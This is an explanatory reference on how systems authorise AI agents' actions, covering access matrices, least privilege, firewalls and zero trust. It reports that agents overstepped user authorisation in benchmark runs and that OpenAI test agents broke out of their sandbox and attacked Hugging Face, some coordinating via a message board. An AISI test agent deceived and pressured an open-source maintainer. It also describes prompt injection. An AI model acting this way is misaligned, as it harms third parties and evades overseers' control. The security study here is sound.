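# How networked systems decide whether an AI agent's action is authorised

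## What makes an agent's action authorised

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Agents read files, call online services, spend money and pass work to other agents, usually with access that belongs to someone else, such as an employee's login or a company's payment account. Deciding which of those actions a computer system should allow is called access control, a field that developed around the shared computers of the 1960s and 1970s. Its vocabulary is still useful, but some of its assumptions about how programs behave do not hold for agents.

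Definitions of "agent" vary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, emphasises using tools and acting for a user. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, emphasises autonomous decisions under limited human supervision. These features complicate access control. For example, suppose Dana, a maintenance manager, tells an agent to buy one pump for at most 200 euros from an approved supplier. The agent reads supplier pages, uses two helper agents and calls a payment service.

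### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the one in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a prompt, which is text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns either a message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as running a command. If it requests a call, the program makes it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop repeats until the model returns a message for the user, and a single turn can include hundreds of calls. So Dana types one sentence, and the loop determines which pages the agent opens, which pump it picks and when it pays.

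In this design, the model never acts directly. It emits a request that ordinary software carries out, so another component can sit between the two and refuse the request. The design also makes access control harder, because whatever a tool returns goes into the same prompt as Dana's instruction. Codex attaches roles such as "developer" and "user" to messages in the prompt to indicate how much weight each should have, but the model still has to apply those weights.

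Prompt injection takes advantage of this by placing text in material that an agent reads, so that the agent treats the text as instructions. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes direct injection, where a user types the malicious text, from indirect injection, where the text is in a web page, a document or the output of a tool. In its example, an email from an unknown sender contains hidden instructions that make the user's email agent collect sensitive messages from the inbox and forward them to the attacker. The agent can do this because it can send email, whereas a chatbot tricked in the same way would have produced a bad answer.

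### Principals, grants and the access matrix

Much of the vocabulary comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which defined a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and hence as the unit of accountability. Agents call for a slightly wider definition, in which a principal is a person, organisation, agent or service that can make requests or grant permissions. Dana, her employer, her agent, each helper and the payment service are all principals. *AuthorityLens* (2026), an analysis of how authority is distributed inside agent systems, allows either a human or a language model to be a principal, provided that others can attribute its contributions to it individually. In one of its examples, a bank's case handler has the same job but quite different powers under two designs. In one design it can pay directly,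 while in the other it can only request payments and a separate reviewer can only approve them.

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request. Authorisation determines whether that requester may perform the requested operation on a particular resource under the current conditions. After a payment service verifies that a request comes from Dana's agent, it must still check whether the agent may pay the requested sum to the specified account.

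Authority is everything a principal can access or bring about, whether or not its task needs it. A grant is the part of that authority that the principal hands to an agent for a task, with its conditions. Dana's authority covers her mailbox, the company's purchasing account and, because she signs off her team's hours, some payroll files. Her grant lets the agent spend up to 200 euros on one pump from an approved supplier. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) make the same distinction and add two smaller units: a permission, which allows one specific operation, and an approval, in which a person explicitly confirms a sensitive operation or an extension of the grant.

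The standard picture of who may do what is the access matrix, which Lampson (1971), in *Protection*, set out as an abstract model of the mechanisms then in use. Rows stand for subjects (his term is "domains"), columns for objects that need protection, and each cell lists the rights that the subject has over the object. For Dana's company a corner of the matrix might look like this:

| Subject | Approved-supplier list | Purchasing account | Payroll files |
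|---|---|---|---|
| Finance office | owner, read, write | owner, read, pay | owner, read, write |
| Dana | read* | read, pay* | read |
| Dana's agent | read* | pay* | none |
| Each helper agent | read | pay | none |

Rights in the matrix also determine who can change it. A subject with the "owner" right over an object can add rights to any cell in that object's column. The asterisk is Lampson's copy flag. A subject that holds a right with the flag can copy that right into another row, with or without the flag. Dana can therefore pass "pay" to her agent, and the agent can pass it to the helpers, but the helpers can't pass it on. Lampson included the flag because without it nobody could stop a subordinate program that was still full of bugs from giving access away at random.

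Most cells in a real access matrix are empty, so systems store the matrix in pieces. They can store each row with its subject, as a list of capabilities (unforgeable references that name an object and permit certain operations on it), or each column with its object, as an access control list. Either way, a cell that contains "pay" can't also specify "one pump" or "at most 200 euros". A spending limit needs something like the more general arrangement Lampson described, in which the owner attaches a procedure to the object. The procedure takes the requester's name, checks its own records and returns a decision.

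A more basic difficulty is that an agent has its own row only if it has its own identity. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post on agent identity, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or work credentials, and that many agents run on a user's machine under that user's account. If an agent uses Dana's credentials or account, the company's file server checks its requests against Dana's row and lets it open the payroll files.

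### Least privilege and complete mediation

Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for protection mechanisms, two of which apply most directly to agents. One is least privilege, the rule that every program and user should work with only the permissions the job needs. This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a permission.

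Least privilege is an old principle, but *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) describes it as rarely achieved. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), it is both more important and harder to achieve with agents, because their value lies in their flexibility, which tempts developers to give them a broad set of tools and credentials at the start. The same paper divides least privilege for agents into levels: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step requires the tool it has selected, what arguments (such as a recipient or an amount) go into the call, how much data comes back, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. A company could restrict Dana's agent to a single payment tool and still let it pay any amount to anyone.

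*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* reports that agents often choose an over-privileged tool when a less privileged one would do, so offering a narrow tool alongside a broad one does not help much. Asking a person to approve each action may not be a reliable check either. The same paper cites a vendor whose users approved 93% of the permission prompts from its coding agent. Those requests may have been fine, but the figure is also what one would expect if users had stopped reading the prompts, a habit that NIST discusses as consent fatigue.

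Complete mediation requires checking authority on every access to every object. The system therefore needs a reliable way to identify the source of every request. Complete mediation also calls for skepticism about any design that saves time by reusing the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed.

Checking every access is difficult when an agent is acting. Zhou and Zhang point out that one action by an agent may set off effects across tools, helper agents and outside services, and a check at the point where the agent makes its call may cover only the first of these. In January 2026, for example, Bolin wrote that Codex's sandbox, the confined environment that limits which files and networks a command can touch, covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that reach the agent through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting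 agents to outside software, have to enforce their own restrictions. Whether every access is checked then depends on several separate developers, some of them unknown to the user.

### How agents differ from ordinary software

Ordinary programs also run on borrowed permissions, but Zhou and Zhang argue that agents differ in where their sequence of operations comes from. Conventional distributed software fixes its sequence of calls in code and keeps its control logic separate from untrusted data. An agent composes the sequence while it runs, using text that mixes instructions with observations. They derive three difficulties from this difference.

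A user gives permission before the agent's plan is complete. Dana cannot list the pages her agent will need, because neither of them knows yet. Booth and colleagues ask the industry how to establish least privilege for an agent whose required actions may not be fully predictable at deployment. This is a practical problem because agents try one route after another. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for this quarter's target figure, which was somewhere in the agent's workspace. The agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had permission broad enough to explore usefully, and that permission also let it list the running processes, leave its workspace to look through the user's home directory, and open a private finance file it found there. It was still exploring when it reached its step limit.

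Text that an agent reads during a task can influence what it does later. Some of this influence is intended. Dana, for example, wants the price on the supplier's page to affect the choice of pump. But such text should inform the agent's decisions without expanding its authority, and this is difficult to achieve. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent sending a report to a partner's contact person. A trusted directory lists Alice as the contact, which settles a choice the user had already authorised. A retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob as well, which is a request for new authority. Both arrive as text in the same prompt, and both are relevant to the task.

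An agent's work can also continue after the conditions that authorised it have changed. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent whose order passes its check and enters a queue. Before the queue's worker program submits the order, new evidence leads the system to cut the agent's trading limit. If the worker treats the queued order as already approved, it will submit an order that is no longer authorised. The problem predates agents. Saltzer and Schroeder considered what to do when an owner withdraws access to a file that somebody is using, since letting the user finish may be unacceptable and cutting the user off may be severely disruptive. With agents, the problem can occur in more places. A helper may keep working after the main agent has changed its plan, a stored copy of some data may outlast the right to read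 the original, and a retry may repeat an order that had already gone through.

### Able, allowed, legitimate

Discussions of agent security often merge three questions: whether an agent can take an action, whether the system's checks allow it, and whether it is legitimate. In this reference, an action is legitimate if a grant covers it, the grant still stands, whoever made the grant was entitled to make it, and the owner of the affected system allows the action. Shajari instead distinguishes what an agent can do, what its identity has permission to do, and what it should currently be allowed to do. He bases the last on up-to-date evidence about the agent and its surroundings. This is close to asking whether a grant still stands, but it gives less prominence to the owner of the affected system.

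The gap between "allowed" and "legitimate" actions was tolerable with human staff because they used their judgement. Shajari observes that an employee may have both the ability and the formal permission to do something, yet hold back because it would be inappropriate or would need a superior's approval. Professional duty and the prospect of dismissal support that restraint. Companies can build some of these controls into software, for example by requiring a second approval, but they cannot deter an agent with the threat of dismissal.

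Zhang and colleagues tested how well agents restrain themselves when nothing stops them. They built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. Each task comes with a short list of actions that the user's instruction does not authorise. The test environment deliberately leaves those actions possible, on the principle that being able to delete files is not permission to delete them. The researchers ran four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort, in three harnesses (the software that runs the loop around a model). Agents took a listed action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs.

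Completing a task did not show that an agent had stayed within its authorisation, since agents overstepped in 19.1% of completed runs. The rate was almost the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). In 87 matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures led to overstepping more often than malicious injected text did, in 23.5% of runs against 17.6%. Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped less often, in 14.0% of runs against 21.6%, but this is a correlation, and the simulated user was always available and never confused. These figures don't estimate how often agents overstep in daily use, because the tasks were based on known failures. They may also miss some overstepping, since only actions on the list counted.

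One of the runs shows that access checks can allow an illegitimate action. A user asked an agent for the cause of a compilation error and let it consult a forum. The agent posted a reply containing sensitive code through the user's account, then reported the correct fix. An ordinary access check would not have blocked the reply, because the account was genuine and had the right to post. The reply was illegitimate because it went beyond what the user had asked for, and this would have been true even if it had contained only thanks.

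Checks can also block legitimate actions. A component that compares tool calls with a policy relies on a description of what each tool does, and Zhou and Zhang note that if this description lists effects the tool cannot produce, the component may block permitted work. Suppose the description of the payment tool wrongly says that it sends order data to an outside analytics firm, which Dana's company forbids. The check then blocks the payment for the pump, even though the grant covers the purchase, Dana was entitled to make the grant, and the supplier is willing to sell.

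### Five ways the purchase can go wrong

Dana's purchase can fail in at least five ways, each of which puts pressure on a different part of the machinery.

1. An impostor poses as Dana's agent. Many services accept an API key or a bearer token, a string of characters that works for anyone who presents it. NIST warns that such strings often lie unprotected in configuration files and logs. Whoever copies the agent's token can place orders in Dana's name.

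2. The agent opens payroll files that Dana's account can reach. No attacker need be involved; the agent may simply be hunting for a cost code. The file server sees a valid account with the right to read.

3. A supplier page tells the agent to pay another account. The agent holds the right to pay and the sum is under 200 euros, so the payee is the only thing wrong. The attacker could not have touched the purchasing account directly and gets at it through a program that can, a pattern that security researchers call the confused deputy.

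4. Both helpers buy a pump. Zhou and Zhang describe nearly this case: an agent with authority to buy one item delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each of them one item. Each keeps to its own limit and together they buy two. A single helper can produce the same result if its first order times out, it tries again, and both orders turn out to have gone through.

5. The supplier forbids automated buyers. Dana's instruction is in order, the price is right and the payment would clear, but the owner of the shop has not agreed to deal with a program.

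Only the impostor case involves a false identity. In the other four failures, the agent is the program Dana set to work, so stricter identity checks would not prevent them.

The supplier's ban is also the case where people disagree about whether anything has gone wrong. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that a user who is entitled to a service should be free to delegate that access to a properly authenticated agent, with a strong presumption against blocking it. On this view, the agent needs no entitlement of its own, because the user is exercising hers through it. The definition of legitimacy above gives the supplier more say, because it requires the owner's permission. How much say the law gives the supplier is a separate question. The technical mechanisms for this case are also the least developed. Booth and colleagues limit NIST's planned project to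 agents inside an enterprise. They leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, and Dana's agent is one of these from the supplier's point of view.

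## Network boundaries and what they cannot decide

Organisations commonly protect their systems with perimeter security, which controls the traffic crossing a network boundary and trusts requests according to which side they come from. Most companies that use agents already have such a boundary, and many confine the agents within a second, smaller one. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI and at the UK's AI Security Institute acted against outside organisations unconnected to the tests. The boundary failed at OpenAI, but the agents at the institute misbehaved even though the boundary there worked as configured.

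### How a perimeter works

The basic component is the firewall. Data crosses a network in packets, each with a header that gives the sender's address, the receiver's address and a port number for the service that should receive it. A firewall compares the header with a list of rules, usually from top to bottom, and applies the first rule that matches. The last rule normally blocks everything that no earlier rule allowed. Most firewalls also track open connections so that the reply to a permitted request can get back in.

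For Dana's pump-buying agent, the rules for outgoing traffic might look like this:

| From | To | Port | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's sandbox | Approved supplier's shop | 443 (encrypted web traffic) | allow |
| Agent's sandbox | Payment service | 443 | allow |
| Agent's sandbox | Company file server | 445 (file sharing) | allow |
| Agent's sandbox | Anywhere else | any | block |

The addresses are numbers, and a shop may share its number with thousands of other sites. Operators therefore often send an agent's web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server that checks each site's name against a list. When the traffic is encrypted, the proxy can usually read the site's name but not the contents of the request, unless the company has set it up to decrypt them.

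Machines behind a company's firewall typically have private addresses. Routers on the public internet do not forward traffic to these addresses, so an outsider can't connect directly to the payroll server. Staff who work elsewhere use a virtual private network, an encrypted link that gives their laptop an address on the private network. Services on that network often do little checking of their own. A database may accept any request from a particular server's address, and an internal software store may serve every machine that presents one shared password.

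An agent's sandbox applies the same idea on a smaller scale. The operator blocks all outgoing traffic from the sandbox except on the few routes that the work requires. Coding agents, for example, often need to install software packages from public collections. The operator can run an internal server that fetches these packages and keeps copies, and allow the agent to connect only to that server.

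### Location as evidence of permission

All of this depends on a seldom-stated assumption that being inside the network is evidence of permission. That was roughly true when a company's computers sat in its own building, because someone generally had to get past reception and log in to a company machine to send a request from inside. The firewall checked neither step, but an inside address suggested that both had happened.

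The approximation got worse long before agents appeared. Remote work gave home laptops, and any malicious software on them, addresses inside the network. Companies moved mail, documents and payroll to cloud services outside the perimeter. Intruders learned to break into one machine and move from there to others. In 2013, for example, intruders entered the network of the US retailer Target with credentials stolen from a refrigeration contractor and installed card-stealing software on the retailer's tills. A firewall between the network and the internet does not filter traffic between machines inside the network. Companies responded by dividing their networks into segments with firewalls between them, and some moved towards zero trust, a design that grants no trust on the basis of network location.

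An agent undermines the premise of perimeter defence without breaking in, because an authorised person places it inside the network and gives it access. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, describes such an agent as a possible "synthetic insider threat". Perimeter defences don't block the agent because its access is authorised, and it could gather data and credentials through steps that are each permitted.

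### OpenAI's evaluations and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could find and exploit software flaws using ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program and retrieve a hidden answer. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the filters that block dangerous cyber activity in its products. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the environment as highly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access and could reach one internal service, a package server called Artifactory, to install software.

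In May 2026, agents in training runs began leaving notes for other agents on that server. According to OpenAI's technical report, they did not need an exploit to do this, because the company had given them shared credentials for the server. Later that month, agents exploited a flaw in the server to reach the internet. OpenAI took the server offline after an outage in early July, fixed the problems it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

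Once outside, the agents looked for solutions to their test and reasoned that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might have some. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset, confirmed that they worked, and posted them for other agents. Nobody had given the agents permission to use them. Over the next three days, agents combined these credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software and ran their own code on 41 of its production servers.

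The agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained production credentials and some internal data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the company's public models and datasets. The agents also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. They attacked OpenAI's own research network too, where they were able to read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

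Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two cases the next day. It had missed earlier chances. One of its teams had noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June an alert led responders to the board again, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.

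Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, independently investigated the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on six days' work at OpenAI's premises. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), about 1,200 agents, all in separate sandboxes, used the unsanctioned channel between 7 and 13 July.

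An agent was about to run code on Hugging Face's systems but hesitated, reasoning that its task did not extend to them. Another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued. Neither the second agent nor OpenAI had authority over Hugging Face's servers, so neither could authorise the action. Some other agents that found the board declined to take part.

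OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives several reasons not to generalise from the case to ordinary use. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage. The agents ran without OpenAI's product safeguards. In a later test, running the model with ChatGPT's usual software and standing instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. The tasks also contributed. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

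### The UK AI Security Institute's tests

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests what advanced models can do. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which agents built on seven models attempted a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters, as OpenAI had, but unlike OpenAI it had deliberately opened internet access so that agents could download tools and work under conditions like those of a human attacker.

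The sandbox held, and no agent tried to break out of it or attack AISI's own systems. But in 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in a single run. The models had a similar number of attempts (43 and 35), so unequal testing does not explain the gap. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one Mythos 5 agent, so the count overstates the number of independent events.

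That agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. It also sent people messages and files to try to get them to run harmful code. According to the technical report quoted by Willison (2026), the agent seems to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task.

The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances. AISI acknowledges that harm was only narrowly avoided in several cases, and that this depended on people being careful. The activity began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to follow the evaluation as it ran, but its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

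AISI attributes the behaviour partly to its own design choices. A mistake in the prompt led some agents to believe they could solve the challenge only by leaving its intended scope, although others went out of scope even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI also could not determine how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It cautions that a few events under such unusual conditions do not show how often agents would behave this way elsewhere.

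The agents' permissions are less clear than the word "unsanctioned" suggests. AISI writes that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using the open internet or deceiving people. OpenAI said the prompt did forbid the kind of internet access involved in both of its agent's actions, according to the Australian outlet Country News. These accounts may refer to different parts of the instructions. If OpenAI is right, the network allowed something the prompt prohibited. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it hides the human decisions behind such incidents.

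Mitchell's point is a good reason to blame the people who set up the test as well as the model, but it doesn't make the actions legitimate. Even explicitly prompting the agent to deceive the maintainer would not have made the deception legitimate, because AISI had no right to give permission on behalf of the maintainer or the project.

### Failed containment and excessive access

These incidents were different kinds of failure. Containment fails when traffic crosses a boundary that the operator meant to keep closed, as it did when OpenAI's agents reached the internet. The failure in AISI's tests was one of authority, because the agents' access went beyond what AISI meant to authorise. AISI had opened the connection so that they could download tools, but it also let them write to strangers.

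Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a similar distinction in Scientific American. He separates both cases from earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta, which connected agents to the internet by accident. He thinks the common failure was a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring would probably have shortened both July incidents, but monitoring also requires some account of what the agent may do. OpenAI's staff noticed the message board in June but let the test continue.

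The OpenAI case also involved authority failures. When agents first left notes on the package server, they used a permitted route and credentials that OpenAI had issued. This use was outside the server's purpose, but no rule about addresses or ports would have detected it. Later, the agents presented Hugging Face with exposed credentials for other people's accounts. A login check that tests only whether a credential is valid would accept such a request. The agents reached the internet through a trusted server that made connections they could not make directly, which is an instance of the confused deputy problem.

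Strengthening the boundary of AISI's sandbox would not have helped, because the agents never tested it. AISI had to narrow the agents' internet access or check how they used it. OpenAI had already limited its agents' access to installing packages, but the server that provided this access was not secure enough.

### The case for boundaries

Neither incident gave its operator a reason to abandon network boundaries. A firewall rule has the same effect whether an agent is working properly, following injected text or looking for a way to cheat. Nobody has to work out what the agent intends, and a persuasive web page can't change the rule. This is a considerable advantage over controls that depend on a model's judgement, or on a user who has clicked through dozens of permission prompts.

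Boundaries also limit the damage when something else goes wrong. OpenAI reports that on 9 July an agent gained full control of the machine hosting its sandbox and then tried to reach the internet, but the outbound network controls blocked the attempt. The agent needed another flaw, in the package server, to get out. At AISI, the sandbox kept the institute's other systems separate from agents that were attempting attacks elsewhere.

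The security engineer Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, considers OpenAI's failure an ordinary design error. The agents were isolated from one another, yet all could reach a shared component that had network access. He points out that browser makers assume a sandbox will eventually fail, so they put further barriers and monitoring around it. Willison similarly criticises AISI, saying he was surprised that it had run such agents without any network restrictions, but not by the result.

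Both organisations tightened their boundaries. OpenAI removed the package server from the affected research environment and began restricting outgoing traffic to a small set of approved destinations. High-risk work may no longer reach the internet, even indirectly, except through a controlled service that supplies cached pages for specific needs. OpenAI is also placing independent network controls around the sandbox and around the larger group of machines hosting it, so that a breach of one does not open the other. Agents and compromised services should be unable to alter these controls.

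AISI paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by 1 October the organisation had introduced tighter internet controls and real-time monitoring, reviewed how it designs the tests, and resumed most of its work. Internet access used to be a default for this kind of test, but staff must now justify it for each evaluation.

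Tighter boundaries can hinder research and testing. OpenAI said that its immediate restrictions slowed its research, and AISI had allowed internet access because a test without it would be less realistic. Operators also can't tell from a boundary alone when it has failed. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories moved quickly to lock systems down after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control still lags behind. Both organisations evidently thought this concern had some merit, since they added monitoring along with the new network rules. OpenAI now expects its staff to pause an activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

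### What the firewall can settle about the pump

The rules for Dana's agent would stop some attacks. If the agent follows an instruction on a supplier's page to send Dana's mailbox to an unknown server, the connection fails because no rule allows that destination. The agent might still send the same data to a permitted destination, for example by pasting it into the supplier's contact form.

If payroll files sit on a separate server, the firewall can block the route to it. But if the company keeps them on the same file server as the approved-supplier list, requests for either go to the same address and port, so the firewall can't allow one and block the other. The payment service could also accept connections only from the company's addresses. That would stop an impostor using the agent's stolen token from elsewhere, but not one who had taken over a machine in Dana's office.

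The firewall cannot stop a payment to the wrong account, because the request goes to the right payment service through the right port and the payee's account number is encrypted inside the message. The amount is also irrelevant to the firewall's rule, which gives the same result for 180 euros as for 18,000. If both helpers order a pump, the firewall allows both orders because each is a permitted connection to an approved shop. It does so even if the shop forbids automated buyers, because Dana's company wrote the rule and the rule does not include the supplier's terms.

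The firewall also cannot establish on whose behalf the agent is buying. If a colleague of Dana's who has no right to make purchases starts an agent in the same sandbox, its orders go to the same shop, from the same address and through the same port as those from Dana's agent. A packet header has no field for the person who assigned the task, the limit she set or the purpose of the purchase. To tell the two agents apart, the payment service needs evidence about the particular request and has to check it before any money moves.

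## How zero trust identifies an agent and decides each request

A zero-trust system decides each request for a resource on the evidence for that request, wherever on the network it comes from. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, a group of corporate security chiefs, was publicising the weakness of a single static defence around a large network, before John Kindervag coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, became the standard account.

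Google had built an early version by then, called BeyondCorp. After intruders broke into its network in 2009, the company moved internal applications behind a proxy that staff could reach from the public internet. The proxy checked the identity of both the employee and the laptop, and admitted only Google-managed laptops with their own certificates. Staff in a café went through the same checks as staff in the office and didn't need a virtual private network. These checks suit people using managed laptops, not AI agents.

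Rose and colleagues advise organisations to assume that an attacker is already inside the network. They compare a trusted zone to an airport, where everyone who has passed the security check mingles at the gates. Zero trust shrinks this zone by placing checks as close as possible to each resource. Rose and colleagues expect most organisations to run such checks alongside ordinary perimeters indefinitely. *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* describes example systems that NIST has since worked on with 24 collaborators.

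### One request, step by step

Three components handle a request. The policy enforcement point sits in front of the resource and lets traffic through or blocks it. The policy engine decides whether to allow the request, and the policy administrator carries out that decision by opening or closing the connection. The engine and the administrator together form the policy decision point. A single product may fill several of these roles.

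Suppose Dana's company puts a gateway in front of its purchasing account to act as the enforcement point. Her agent has found a pump for 180 euros and is ready to pay.

1. The agent's software sends a request to the gateway, with a credential that identifies it. It can't go around the gateway, because the payment service accepts the company's orders only from there.
2. The gateway holds the request and forwards the details to the policy administrator. They communicate over a control network that the agent cannot reach.
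3. The administrator passes the request to the policy engine. The engine gathers evidence about the requester, its machine and the account, then approves or denies the request and logs the decision.
4. If the engine approves, the administrator configures the gateway to open a connection. It may also issue a credential that works only for this session.
5. The agent sends its payment order through the connection.
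6. The administrator closes the connection when the work is done, when time runs out or when a security alert changes the engine's decision.

The session covers only the purchasing account. If the agent looks for a cost code in the payroll files, that request needs a new decision. The engine can refuse it, as long as the agent is using its own identity and not Dana's.

Rose and colleagues are less clear about how often the engine has to decide. They define zero trust in terms of "per-request access decisions", but one of their principles allows the engine to grant access per session and rely on a check of the requester made "sometime recently". The difference is small for a person who opens the payroll system twice a day, but an agent could use a session opened for one order to place a second order a minute later without a new decision. To prevent this for payments, the gateway would have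 to consult the engine about every order.

### How the policy engine reaches a decision

Rose and colleagues call the engine's procedure a trust algorithm and divide its inputs into five categories. The right-hand column shows what each might contain for the pump purchase.

| Input | General contents | Pump purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Access request | The resource, and the requester's software and version | Pay from the purchasing account, using version 3 of the purchasing agent |
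| Subject database | Known people and programs, with their attributes and privileges | The agent works for Dana, who may make purchases |
| Asset database | The recorded state of each machine, for comparison with its observed state | The sandbox has the approved software and current security updates |
| Resource requirements | Minimum conditions for access, set by those responsible for the resource | Payments go only to approved suppliers |
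| Threat intelligence | Reports of attacks, malware and newly found flaws | No reported theft of this agent's credentials |

Trust algorithms differ in how they combine this evidence. A criteria-based algorithm has a list of conditions for each resource and grants access only if the request meets all of them. A score-based algorithm calculates a confidence level from the weighted sources of evidence and grants access if it exceeds a threshold. If the score is low, the engine can reduce access instead of refusing it, for example by letting the requester read a file but not change it.

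Algorithms also differ in how they use history. A singular algorithm evaluates each request by itself, which is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the requester's role. A contextual algorithm also uses the requester's recent behaviour. In one example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 staff records a day, and the system sends an alert when the count suddenly passes 100. A singular algorithm would miss this change because each request is ordinary by itself. Rose and colleagues prefer contextual algorithms, though they acknowledge that an organisation's existing systems may not support one.

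### The pump purchase with numbers

A criteria-based decision is a conjunction, meaning that every condition must be true. For the pump purchase, the company could use this rule:

allow = K ∧ D ∧ E ∧ S ∧ (a ≤ 200)

Here K means that the requester has proved it holds the agent's secret key. D means that the company's register lists the agent as working for Dana and Dana as a permitted buyer. E means that the agent's software and machine are in an approved state, S means that the payee's account belongs to an approved supplier, and a is the amount of the order in euros. A contextual algorithm can also track s, the sum already spent on this task, and replace the last condition with s + a ≤ 200.

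| Order | Singular rule | Contextual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 180 euros to an approved supplier | allow | allow |
| 215 euros to an approved supplier | deny (amount) | deny (amount) |
| 180 euros to an account named in an injected instruction | deny (payee) | deny (payee) |
| A second order for 180 euros to an approved supplier | allow | deny (total of 360 euros) |

The contextual rule catches the second pump only because the pumps are expensive. Two pumps at 90 euros each would pass, so the company would also need a condition on the number of pumps. If both helper agents order at the same moment, the engine may check each order before recording the other and find s = 0 both times.

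The rule also relies on information that a zero-trust system may not have. The engine needs the amount and the payee, but the inputs that Rose and colleagues describe mostly concern the requester, its machine and the resource, so the gateway would have to read the payment order itself. Someone must also have given the engine Dana's limit.

Suppose the company uses a score instead. Identity has a weight of 0.4, and the state of the machine, the payee and normal behaviour have a weight of 0.2 each. Each factor counts fully or not at all, and the threshold is 0.75. When the agent tries to pay the attacker's account, the payee factor is zero, but the score is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.8, so the engine allows the payment. If the company lowers the weight of identity to 0.3 and raises the weight of the payee to 0.3, the score falls to 0.7 and the engine denies the payment.

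More generally, if the weights add up to 1 and the threshold is τ, a request that fails only a factor of weight w scores 1 − w. It is blocked only if w ≥ 1 − τ, where 1 − τ is 0.25 in this example. A payee weight of 0.2 therefore lets the agent pay unapproved suppliers if everything else looks normal. An engineer could adopt this rule just by setting the weight, though no finance office would write it down. If the weights are part of a vendor's proprietary algorithm, which Rose and colleagues mention as a possibility, the finance office may never find out. A company can avoid this by treating firm requirements, such as an approved payee, as criteria and using scores for evidence that is a matter of degree, such as an order at an unusual hour.

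### AuthZEN, a common interface for decisions

Rose and colleagues warned that the components of a zero-trust system often have no open standard for exchanging information, which can lock an organisation into one supplier's products. The OpenID Foundation's AuthZEN specification covers the exchange between enforcement and decision points. NIST expects a standard interface like this to make detailed authorisation possible at a larger scale.

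An AuthZEN request has four parts: a subject, an action, a resource and a context. For the pump, the subject is Dana's agent, the action is "pay", the resource is the purchasing account, and the context contains the amount, the payee and the time. The decision point returns true or false, and can add information such as a reason. The company could then buy its gateway from one vendor and its policy engine from another, or put the same engine behind several gateways.

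AuthZEN standardises the format of an authorisation request but leaves the policy to the organisation. It also does not check that the context in the request is accurate. If the gateway copies a field reading "supplier approved: yes" from the agent's own message, an injected instruction can set that field. The gateway should take the payee from the payment order and look it up in the supplier list itself.

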